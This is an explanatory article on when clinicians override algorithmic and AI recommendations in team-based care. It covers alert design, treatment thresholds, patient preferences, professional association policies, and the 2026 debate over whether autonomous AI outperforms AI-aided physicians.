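# Physician override of algorithmic recommendations and clinical judgement in team-based care

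## What an override is and where it happens in care

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. This advice, called a recommendation, may concern a diagnosis, a test, a treatment, a dose or the urgency of the case. Physicians can usually reject it. An *override* is a clinician's decision to act against a recommendation they have seen, or not to act on it. HL7 (2024), which writes technical standards for health records, requires record systems to let a prescriber override a drug warning and to store the reason.

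*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the output, the patient may undergo a needless biopsy and face its consequences. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the choice not to biopsy. If the endocrinologist overrides the tool and it was right, the patient's cancer treatment is delayed and the endocrinologist may be liable, which is why the paper uses the case in an argument about blame.

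At that moment, nobody in the room knows whether the physician or the software is right. A biopsy would usually settle it, but the override is the decision not to do one, so there may never be proof that a correct override was correct. Thyroid software can advise on more than how suspicious a nodule looks. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* describes modules that suggest whether to take a needle biopsy, how long to wait before the next scan and when to refer for surgery, with a licensed clinician confirming the final decision.

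### How the systems present their advice

The simplest systems check orders against fixed rules. When a physician prescribes a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record and shows a warning if it finds a listed problem: an interaction with another drug, a recorded allergy or, in HL7's example, a pregnancy in a patient about to receive tetracycline. On a hospital ward, the warning is often an interruptive alert, a pop-up that requires a response. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), clinicians at a Boston hospital described how literally the software applies these rules. Opioids cause itching, and if someone recorded the itching as an allergy long ago, every new opioid order triggers an allergy warning and the prescriber has to state again that the allergy is not real. Another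 clinician described sending the pharmacy a note explaining the override, but the alert still appeared.

A *soft stop* is an alert that lets the clinician continue after acknowledging the warning, while a *hard stop* blocks the order. Some hard stops lift after a substantial further step, such as a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, 2018). A physician cannot override that kind of hard stop alone. Pharmacists and nurses meet hard stops too, because they can also block the dispensing or administering of a drug (ISMP, *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds*, 2023).

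The meanings of "hard stop" and "soft stop" vary, which matters when comparing studies. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on, and a soft stop as one that the prescriber can close without deciding anything. An alert that requires a click of acknowledgement is a hard stop by this definition but a soft stop by the one above. The paper also lists two gentler devices: passive alerts, which need no response, and pre-filled defaults, which put a value into the order form, such as a three-, five- or seven-day supply of opioids. The prescriber overrides a default by entering a different value.

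Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic, estimates which hospital patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model runs without a clinician's order. It uses 66 features to produce a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. An alert appears once the score passes a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, and each health system then chooses its own. The health system in *Alert to Action* instead sorted patients into four risk categories and showed interruptive alerts only for the high and very high ones.

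The threshold determines in advance which patients will trigger an alert that a clinician can override. Patients below it trigger no alert, which a busy clinician may take as reassurance. Overriding a sepsis alert can also be hard to notice, because the clinician examines the patient, finds nothing alarming, closes the alert and starts no treatment.

Software that reads images often marks a spot on a mammogram, or on the live video during a colonoscopy, for the clinician to look at again. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, argues that such advice takes little effort to check, because the clinician only has to inspect the marked region. Other programs assign the image a category, as the thyroid tool did. Sánchez also describes an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease that returns its result without a specialist reading the images at the point of care, so no specialist is there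 to override it.

A language model generates text in answer to open questions and can propose a diagnosis or a whole treatment plan. According to Sánchez, checking such a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Fluent wording may also convey more confidence than is warranted, though Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such model fits into an ordinary visit. Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, first built decision trees into its records to give reminders for some common conditions. It then added a language model, AI Consult, that clinicians consulted by pressing a button. In the version studied, the model runs in the background each time the clinician finishes a field such as diagnosis or medications, and it returns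 a colour, a rationale and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before going on. It is a soft stop because the clinician still makes the final decision.

Regulation of these products is uneven. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often develop emergency-department risk scores locally and without regulation, whereas diagnostic software in radiology is regulated as a medical device. The generative models in primary care are often general-purpose products that medical-device rules don't cover.

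### Four possible results

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or override it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses names for these four combinations that also suit medicine, although its experiment was about used-car prices. The examples here return to the thyroid nodule.

| | Clinician follows the recommendation | Clinician overrides the recommendation |
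|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct adherence: a biopsy finds the cancer | Detrimental override: the cancer goes undiagnosed for longer |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Detrimental adherence: the patient has a needless biopsy | Corrective override: the patient avoids a needless biopsy |

An *appropriate override* is one that reviewers or later events show to have been the better choice for the patient. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that clinicians reject, and it counts both corrective and detrimental overrides. Suppose that software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and that two physicians each override ten, always replacing wrong recommendations with right decisions. The first rejects seven wrong recommendations and three right ones, and so makes 90 − 3 + 7 = 94 good decisions. The second rejects three wrong recommendations and seven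 right ones, and so makes 90 − 7 + 3 = 86. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the first does better than a physician who accepts every recommendation and makes 90 good decisions, while the second does worse.

That last physician would have done fairly well without judging any individual case, so *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves the term *appropriate reliance* for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

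An override does not by itself indicate carelessness, either. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists several innocent explanations, including a duplicate message, an exception the clinician already knew about, and an alert that arrived at the wrong point in the work.

The table leaves out what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. An endocrinologist who already suspected cancer when the software suggested it counts as having followed the advice, even if the advice changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that starts from the user's first judgement and looks at cases where the advice conflicts with it. In these cases, a user who was right may keep or abandon that judgement when given wrong advice, and a user who was wrong may accept or reject the right advice. A study that records only final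 decisions cannot distinguish these outcomes.

Tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment, have overruled software that followed the guidelines correctly. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* describes cases in which the reasons included other illnesses, toxicity from earlier treatment and the patient's preference, none of which the software had in its input. *Patient preferences* are what a patient wants from care, including which risks, burdens and outcomes the patient will accept. A more formal term is *utility*, a number for how good or bad an outcome is to a particular person, separate from how likely it is. The right recommendation may differ for two patients with the same nodule and the same 5% chance of cancer if one finds the uncertainty unbearable and the other dreads the biopsy more.

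### Clinicians' habits and the team around them

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the clinician misses something the system did not flag. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* covers a setting where both can happen. A physician might drop a suitable drug because of a false warning (commission) or sign a dangerous prescription because no warning appeared (omission). *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) gives a bedside example of omission, in which a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything".

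*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. An example is a cardiologist who discards an accurate result only because it contradicts a first impression. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* warns against such hasty dismissals.

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in attention after many irrelevant or wrong alerts, and it can lead to the same click for a different reason. In Limongi's editorial, for example, a ward nurse gets a third sepsis alert in one night for patients she considers stable and dismisses it by reflex. Ray and colleagues (2026) caution that the criteria for deciding when alert fatigue is present are poorly defined. A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, because the alerts may have been wrong.

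*Deskilling* is a clinician's loss of a skill because a tool now does the task. An example would be an endoscopist who, after months of using software that marks polyps, overlooks more of them without it than before first using it.

Most of these terms describe one person at a screen, but much of medicine is *team-based care*, in which several clinicians share responsibility for one patient. For example, a physician prescribes a drug, a pharmacist checks the dose and a nurse gives it. Team members can have different powers to override. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a hospital in Shenzhen where physicians may override any AI recommendation. Nurses there may refuse a suggested task, such as a reminder to measure vital signs, but must consult a physician before overriding advice on diagnosis or treatment. The system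 logs every override for audit.

A *hand-off* is the transfer of information about a patient, and responsibility for that patient, from one clinician or team to another, as when a night physician takes over a ward from the day physician. Information about overrides can be lost in a hand-off. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, note that some of the reasons clinicians select defer to another party, but other users often cannot see those reasons. A day physician may override a warning expecting a colleague to monitor the patient, and the colleague may never learn of it.

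### Three views of the override

Physicians' organisations hold that physicians must make the final decision. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says that technology may take over more of the information processing, but physicians remain responsible for balancing risks and for decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

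The opposing view appeared in the medical journal JAMA the same month. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and colleagues argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than a physician, with or without AI, in cognitive work such as diagnosis or managing a chronic disease. They expect that people who correct a consistently better model will on balance make its results worse.

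The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues regard this as a weak safeguard because it assumes that clinicians short of time and attention can reliably catch the errors of complex systems. They also argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. One can accept these criticisms and still want physicians to keep the override, as long as it isn't treated as a safety system.

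Much of the disagreement is about facts. The American Medical Association has a strong practical case if physicians' overrides mostly resemble those of the physician who finished with 94 good decisions, while Emanuel and colleagues have one if they mostly resemble those of the physician who finished with 86. That depends on how often clinicians override, how often they are right to, and whether a physician with a model does better than the model alone. The charge that physician override is a weak safeguard depends more on how often clinicians accept wrong advice. Deskilling could change the answers over time, because good overrides rely on judgement that years of using the software might weaken. The argument from patient preferences assumes that the overriding physician knows what the patient wants, which in team-based care may depend on what several earlier clinicians asked, wrote down and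 passed on.

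## The case for leaving the final decision with the physician

A physician can have good reason to override a recommendation even when the software has estimated the patient's risk correctly. Advice to treat depends partly on how likely the patient is to have the disease, a matter of fact that a model may estimate better than any physician. It also depends on how bad a needless treatment would be compared with a missed disease, and patients differ about that. Defenders of the physician's final say start from this difference, and add that physicians may have information that the software lacks and that someone must be accountable for what happens to the patient.

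### Value judgements inside a recommendation

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, compares two boys whose doctors are considering growth hormone. The first is eight and very short for his age. He produces hardly any growth hormone in a stimulation test because of a rare mutation, and treating him is uncontroversial. The second boy is 14. His height has always been at the 10th percentile, his bones are maturing on schedule, and he has no known cause of short stature. His hormone level peaks at 8 in the test. Doctors in the United States consider a peak above 10 normal, while those in many other countries consider anything above 7 normal, so he would be classed as deficient in the United States but not in those countries.

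Experts could agree on a cut-off and still disagree about whether to treat the boy. Yu and colleagues attribute at least half of the controversy to the trade-off between risks and benefits, which each party weighs differently. The endocrinologist may weigh two years of daily injections, with their rare adverse effects, against a probable gain of little or no height. The boy may feel that even a chance of two extra centimetres is worth it. The insurer and the drug's manufacturer may disagree with both.

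The review then presents the case to GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, three times with the same facts, telling it to respond as the treating physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. The review treats this ability to adopt a viewpoint as desirable, but that doesn't settle whose viewpoint a hospital's system will adopt. Without an instruction, the model still has a default answer, which reflects choices its developers made in training. In one stage of training, people write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. For InstructGPT, an earlier model from the same company, about 40 contractors did this work. The company screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, but that sensitivity doesn't amount to knowing what one 14-year-old wants.

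Much simpler software involves such choices too. Laboratories use a creatinine blood test to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, and the estimate helps determine who can have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for Black patients to make it more accurate. Major hospitals objected that the adjustment delayed eligibility for transplants, and a national task force eventually recommended an equation without race. Someone had to weigh accuracy against fairer access, and a physician who saw only the final number on a screen could easily have missed that choice.

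### Working out a treatment threshold

Medical decision analysis, which dates from the 1950s, separates facts from values. The analyst lists the available decisions and the possible outcomes of each, estimates each outcome's probability, and assigns it a utility. The best decision has the highest expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Yu and colleagues note that many practising clinicians don't know the method, although analysts have used it for individual patients and for national advice on colorectal cancer screening.

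Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a simple version in 1975, for a physician who must either treat or not treat and has no further test to order. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't, both measured on the same scale of utility. Treatment brings the benefit *B* with probability *p* and the harm *H* with probability 1 − *p*. Compared with doing nothing, its expected gain is therefore

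*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

Treatment is worthwhile when this is above zero, that is, when *pB* is greater than *H* − *pH*. Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, so the physician should treat when *p* exceeds the threshold

*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Two patients with the same 20% risk of a disease can need different decisions. The first fears the disease far more than the treatment, so the benefit is nine times the harm and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This patient should have the treatment, because the risk is above the threshold. With *H* set at 1, the expected gain is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. The second patient minds the side effects much more, so harm and benefit are equal and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. This patient should not have the treatment, because the expected gain would be 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6.

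Software with a single threshold gives both patients the same advice, which is wrong for one of them. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the 20% estimate was already correct. On its supporters' own terms, this is the best argument for an override, because it applies however accurate the model's predictions become. If the software recommends treating the second patient, a physician who knows how that patient feels about side effects should reject the advice.

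Any threshold also implies a ratio of harm to benefit, even if the programmers had none in mind. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) gives the example of a program that recommends follow-up when the probability of cancer is above 80%. By the formula, that threshold treats a needless follow-up as four times as bad as catching a cancer is good, which few patients would accept for a biopsy. The number is only an illustration, but in the setup the article describes, the doctor sees the recommendation without the probability or the threshold, and so can't tell what ratio it implies.

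### Who sets the threshold

The Stanford article summarises a commentary in Nature Medicine by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues, who compare this arrangement with two others. In one, the software asks about the patient's attitude to risk and sets a personal threshold by itself. In the other, the software shows the doctor the probability along with the recommendation, and the doctor sets the threshold based on what they know about the patient. Creel and colleagues prefer this last arrangement, as did patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University, who rejected both versions that left the doctor out.

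They also suggest a short questionnaire before the examination. Patients might say, for instance, whether they worry more about the danger of surgery for a harmless tumour or of missing a cancer. Someone who badly wants to avoid treatment might get a threshold of 90%, and someone who most fears a missed cancer a much lower one. But once the patient has filled in the form, software could apply the answers without a doctor. The threshold formula shows that the patient's values must enter the decision, but not that a physician has to enter them. A nurse or pharmacist who had asked the patient could do it as well.

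The way researchers measure utilities strengthens the case for a physician, or at least for a conversation. In the simplest method, people rate a state of health on a scale, say from 1 to 10, but this handles uncertainty poorly. In a *time trade-off*, the person says how many years in good health would be worth as much as a longer period in worse health. If eight healthy years seem as good as ten years with the condition, the condition has a utility of 0.8. In the *standard gamble*, the person chooses between living with the condition for certain and taking a gamble that brings either normal health or death. The researcher changes the odds until the person has no preference. If that happens when the chance of normal health is 90%, the condition has a utility of 0.9.

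These interviews take time, so researchers often survey a sample of the population and use its average. An average is of little use to our two patients, whose values differ from each other and perhaps from everyone else's. The answers also depend on the wording. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that surgery for lung cancer appealed to people more when they were told the chance of living than when they were told the chance of dying. A physician can notice that a patient is confused, explain the choice another way and ask again, but can also word the choice to get the answer he or she hoped for.

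### When physicians misjudge what patients want

All this relies on physicians to understand what their patients want, which many physicians do badly. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (BMJ, 2012), Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn used the term "preference misdiagnosis" for cases where a doctor gets the disease right and the patient's wishes wrong. The error is silent because no laboratory test detects it, and a patient who never heard of the alternative may not complain.

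Some of the evidence comes from breast cancer. Doctors believed that 71% of patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would put living as long as possible among their top priorities, but only 59% did. These figures compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with what patients reported, so they don't measure how often a doctor misreads a person after a long conversation. But they suggest that a doctor who relies on experience instead of that conversation may be badly wrong about what a patient wants.

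Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of the two kinds of patient at 20% risk. Software that treats everyone is right for half of them, and so is software that treats nobody. A physician who guesses each patient's values no better than a coin toss is also right for half, although the decisions look personal. Overriding the software because of a patient's preferences improves care only if the physician can tell the two kinds of patient apart.

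Patients may not know their own preferences at first. Mulley and colleagues cite a study in which 40% fewer men wanted surgery for an enlarged prostate after learning of the risk to sexual function. A questionnaire completed before the appointment, like the one Creel and colleagues propose, might record a man's preference before anyone has explained the choice to him. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* recommends treating a patient's preference much like any other diagnosis, by forming a provisional view and then checking it by going through the options with the patient.

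Defenders of the physician's final say can accept this and still prefer a physician to a fixed threshold, which takes no account of the individual. But they can't assume that patients would have wanted every override made in their name. The evidence also doesn't rule out using software to ask patients what they prefer, and researchers have begun to measure how language models respond when told a patient's preferences.

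### Facts missing from the model

The second reason for keeping the override is that physicians, who are often in the room with the patient, may have information that is missing from the model's data. This is partly why tumour boards have overruled software that followed the guidelines correctly. A physician may also see that a patient is too frail for the recommended operation, or learn that nobody at home can help with injections.

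Software sometimes misreads information that is in the patient's record. *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports an example from the American Medical Association's annual meeting in June 2026. The Mississippi physician Avani Patel told colleagues about an AI program that reported an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 11.2 and diagnosed diabetes. An HbA1c of 11.2% would be far into the diabetic range, but the number was the patient's haemoglobin, for which 11.2 suggests at most mild anaemia. The anecdote is second-hand, since Patel heard it from another delegate. It is also a weak argument for physicians in particular, because anyone who looked at the laboratory report could have caught the mistake, but it shows why someone should be able to stop a recommendation before it becomes a prescription.

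Even if no one changes a model, a change in the data, called *dataset shift*, can also make it less accurate than it was in testing. Yu and colleagues list new diseases and changes in medical practice and the patient population among the causes. They add that values shift too, so a recommendation that once matched what most patients wanted may no longer do so.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital turned off an earlier version of the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began to produce spurious alerts. Physicians had little experience of COVID-19 either, but they knew there was a pandemic, and the model had no way to take that into account.

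The Michigan case supports human control more clearly than it supports individual overrides. A hospital committee solved the problem by switching the model off for everyone. If the hospital had relied on case-by-case overrides, each physician would have had to work out alone, during a pandemic, that the alerts no longer meant what they used to. Overrides might still have alerted the hospital to the problem if someone had been counting them. Yu and colleagues recommend regular monitoring and retraining, which are also institutional responsibilities.

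### Answering for the decision

In an October 2026 commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine, quoted at length in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at tasks such as diagnosing from written cases and health records. But they argue that choosing tests, treatments and follow-up means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they don't think this has a single correct answer. Trials and guidelines reflect the people whom researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that no trial measured. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

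They conclude that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They argue this partly on the grounds that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. This is plausible but needs evidence, because having something to lose can also make decisions worse. A physician who fears blame may order a scan that the patient doesn't need. The point about seeing the patient again fits a family doctor better than a hospital physician who never sees the patient again after a night shift.

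Accountability would matter even if it didn't improve decisions. A patient harmed by a treatment can reasonably want to know who chose it and why, and want that person to answer for the choice. Software can generate an explanation, but it has no licence to lose and gives up nothing by apologising. A hospital or developer could also answer for a decision, by investigating it and paying compensation, so the need for someone to answer doesn't by itself mean it has to be the treating physician.

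Parsons and Rodman get closer to that conclusion by adding a condition. In their view, nobody truly owns a decision without thinking it through and having a personal stake in the result. A hospital executive has a stake but doesn't reason about the individual patient. A physician who approves a long list of recommendations without thinking about them doesn't own those decisions either, despite having signed for them. The argument therefore supports leaving the final decision with the physician only if the physician works through the case.

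### What the medical associations said in 2026

Physicians' organisations turned these arguments into policy during 2026. In June, the American Medical Association adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Under the resolution, the association's leaders are to press for laws requiring AI tools to work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and to respect good practice when patients move between clinicians. At the same meeting, the association opposed letting AI replace physicians' review when insurers decide what to cover.

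Delegates didn't all agree on the timing. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, wanted more study before a resolution, though she too said that physicians should verify the software's output. Leanna Knight, a delegate for physicians in training, feared that companies or health systems would deploy AI mostly in underserved communities, leaving vulnerable patients with "algorithmic care" while others saw a doctor. Her objection is serious where a physician would otherwise be available, but where none is, the fair comparison is with no care or a long wait.

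The framework that the American Medical Association published in August is less defensive than the June resolution. In it, the AMA says it does not aim to preserve every task that physicians now perform, and it expects some work to pass to other clinicians, patients and technology, with physicians helping to decide which. It also asks medical educators to preserve the independent expertise that oversight requires. When Axios asked about the essay by Emanuel and colleagues, John Whyte of the AMA also distinguished tasks from the profession, saying that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. That may be so, but Emanuel and colleagues also count prescribing treatments and managing chronic diseases among the tasks at which AI rivals or outperforms doctors, and it is harder to argue that those are not the practice of medicine.

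The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, said in 2024 that AI should "complement and not supplant" the decisions of physicians and other clinicians (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*, 2024). Its new position paper, announced on 31 August (ACP, 2026), still emphasises physicians' judgement but is more specific about exceptions. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the college now holds that autonomous AI should be rare, handle only simple, low-risk decisions, and always allow someone to bring in a clinician. The college treats deskilling as an ethical matter because patients are harmed when the software errs and their physician has lost the skill to notice.

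Both associations represent people whose work and income depend on the answer, and their statements of position are not evidence that physicians' overrides help patients. The AMA has come close to making its own position depend on such evidence. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association published a framework in October setting out that standard for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The association has also proposed a framework for liability, and it answers the question in the title of *Who can be licensed as a physician?* with "Not AI". The October standard is hard to reconcile with a rule that AI must always work under a physician. If evidence can justify giving a system some clinical authority, it could in principle justify giving it the final say on some decisions.

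## The case for letting the model decide where it performs better

Psychologists debated whether experts should overrule a formula long before hospitals had software that gave advice. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people. In the *clinical* method, an expert considers the facts and reaches a conclusion. In the *statistical* method, a fixed rule combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. He counted one as favoring the clinical method, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the statistical method did as well or better.

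Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe one of these early studies, from 1941, of patients with schizophrenia about to receive electroshock therapy. A scale predicted each patient's outcome by combining 30 ratings from the history and examination, and psychiatrists made their own predictions at a conference. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists for 52%. For the 139 who did not improve, the scale was correct in 85% of cases and the psychiatrists in 49%. Many of the ratings were themselves clinical impressions, so the scale's advantage came from combining the psychiatrists' observations better.

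By 1996 there were 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole and bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. Training and experience made little difference. So many ties mean that the formula's advantage was often small, but Grove and Meehl argue that a tie still favours the formula because it usually costs less.

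Many clinicians replied that they used both methods, which works as long as the two agree. When the methods disagree about a patient, the physician must decide whether to follow the algorithm or override it.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Someone who then learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, which has no variable for broken legs because they were too rare in the data for anyone to include one. In a medical equivalent, software recommends tetracycline, and the patient then tells the nurse she is pregnant, which her record does not yet show.

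Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the exception in a 1989 review in Science, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*. They agreed that clinicians could in principle beat a formula by spotting such cases. But in the studies they reviewed, clinicians who were free to change the formula's conclusions found too many exceptions and made more wrong changes than right ones. The three thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding more sparingly, though nobody had tested this properly.

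A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override the model because anyone can check it and it almost settles whether the professor will go out. Others can't check a physician's impression that a patient doesn't look like they're having a heart attack, and it is weaker evidence, but it can feel just as decisive. Every patient also has something unusual about them, so a clinician who looks for a reason to make an exception will generally find one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl added that clinicians often never learn how their predictions turned out, so it is hard for them to learn which kinds of exception were worth making.

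These studies were about predicting facts, such as the probability *p* in the treatment threshold, so they don't weaken the case for overriding a recommendation because of what the patient wants.

### The JAMA essay of August 2026

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* extends Meehl's argument from prediction to most of the thinking a physician does. Zeke Emanuel wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, and two people with money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company. His father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has invested in OpenAI and Curai. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, however, Vinod Khosla describes Curai as a start-up where doctors supervise AI assistants.

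The essay lists five cognitive tasks at which generative AI "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) report the main results behind this claim.

| Task | Comparison | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint, 159 simulated consultations | 97% | 50% |
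| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first, 377 complex cases (physicians saw 302 of them) | 60% | 15.9% |
| Choosing tests | Correct diagnoses in 56 difficult cases on a fixed budget | About four times as many, at 19.1% lower cost | — |
| Prescribing | Appropriate treatment in simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
| Managing chronic disease | Median time to the best insulin dose, randomised trial | 15 days | More than 56 days |

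The gaps are large, but several comparisons put the physicians at a disadvantage. In the test-choosing study they worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few would do with a difficult case. The insulin trial involved real patients, but it compared a tool that adjusted doses day by day with care that followed the usual schedule of clinic appointments. It shows that software can adjust doses faster, but provides little evidence about whether software makes better dosing decisions than physicians.

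The prescribing task has a different problem because the essay defines it as "guideline-concordant treatment", or treatment that follows the guidelines. By that measure, a physician who departs from a guideline because the patient would rather avoid surgery has made an error.

Emanuel and colleagues exclude radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and they acknowledge that some recent studies found physicians equal or better, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced the ones behind the essay's favourable results. But if an old model beat physicians at a task, its successors probably can too, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about current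 ones. So it is reasonable to discount the old failures, provided the old successes came from fair tests.

### Why correcting a better model can make care worse

The essay's most disputed claim is that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, physicians who correct it will on balance make care worse. Emanuel and colleagues base this partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel also argued that if the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it has far more chances to introduce an error than to remove one.

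A little algebra shows how strong this effect is. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right. Let *c* be the share of wrong recommendations that the physician corrects, and *s* the share of right ones that the physician spoils. For each recommendation, the physician changes the expected number of good decisions by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *as*.

This is above zero only when *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the model is right 90% of the time, the physician must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 99% accuracy the ratio must exceed 99, and at 99.9% it must exceed 999.

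Suppose a physician overrides half of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, a ratio of 10. Out of 1,000 recommendations from the 90% model, the physician corrects 50 errors and introduces 45, for a net gain of 5 good decisions. With the 99% model, the same physician corrects 5 errors and introduces about 50, for a net loss of about 45. Patients are still better off with the 99% model, with about 945 good decisions instead of 905, but that model alone would have made 990.

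The calculation assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the physician's habits stay the same as the model improves, but neither has to be true. Stopping one fatal dose may outweigh the harm of many needless overrides. A physician who follows Meehl's rule for broken legs and intervenes only when something is plainly wrong, as when software processes a haemoglobin result as a blood-sugar result, might override almost no correct recommendations.

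Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that physicians will be so restrained. One is algorithm aversion. According to Medical Economics, they write that about 75% of studies on the subject found it, that it persists after people learn the algorithm is more accurate, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. In the formula, aversion raises *s*. The argument depends on it, because a physician who accepted every recommendation would do exactly as well as the model alone, so a team can do worse than the model only if someone rejects good advice.

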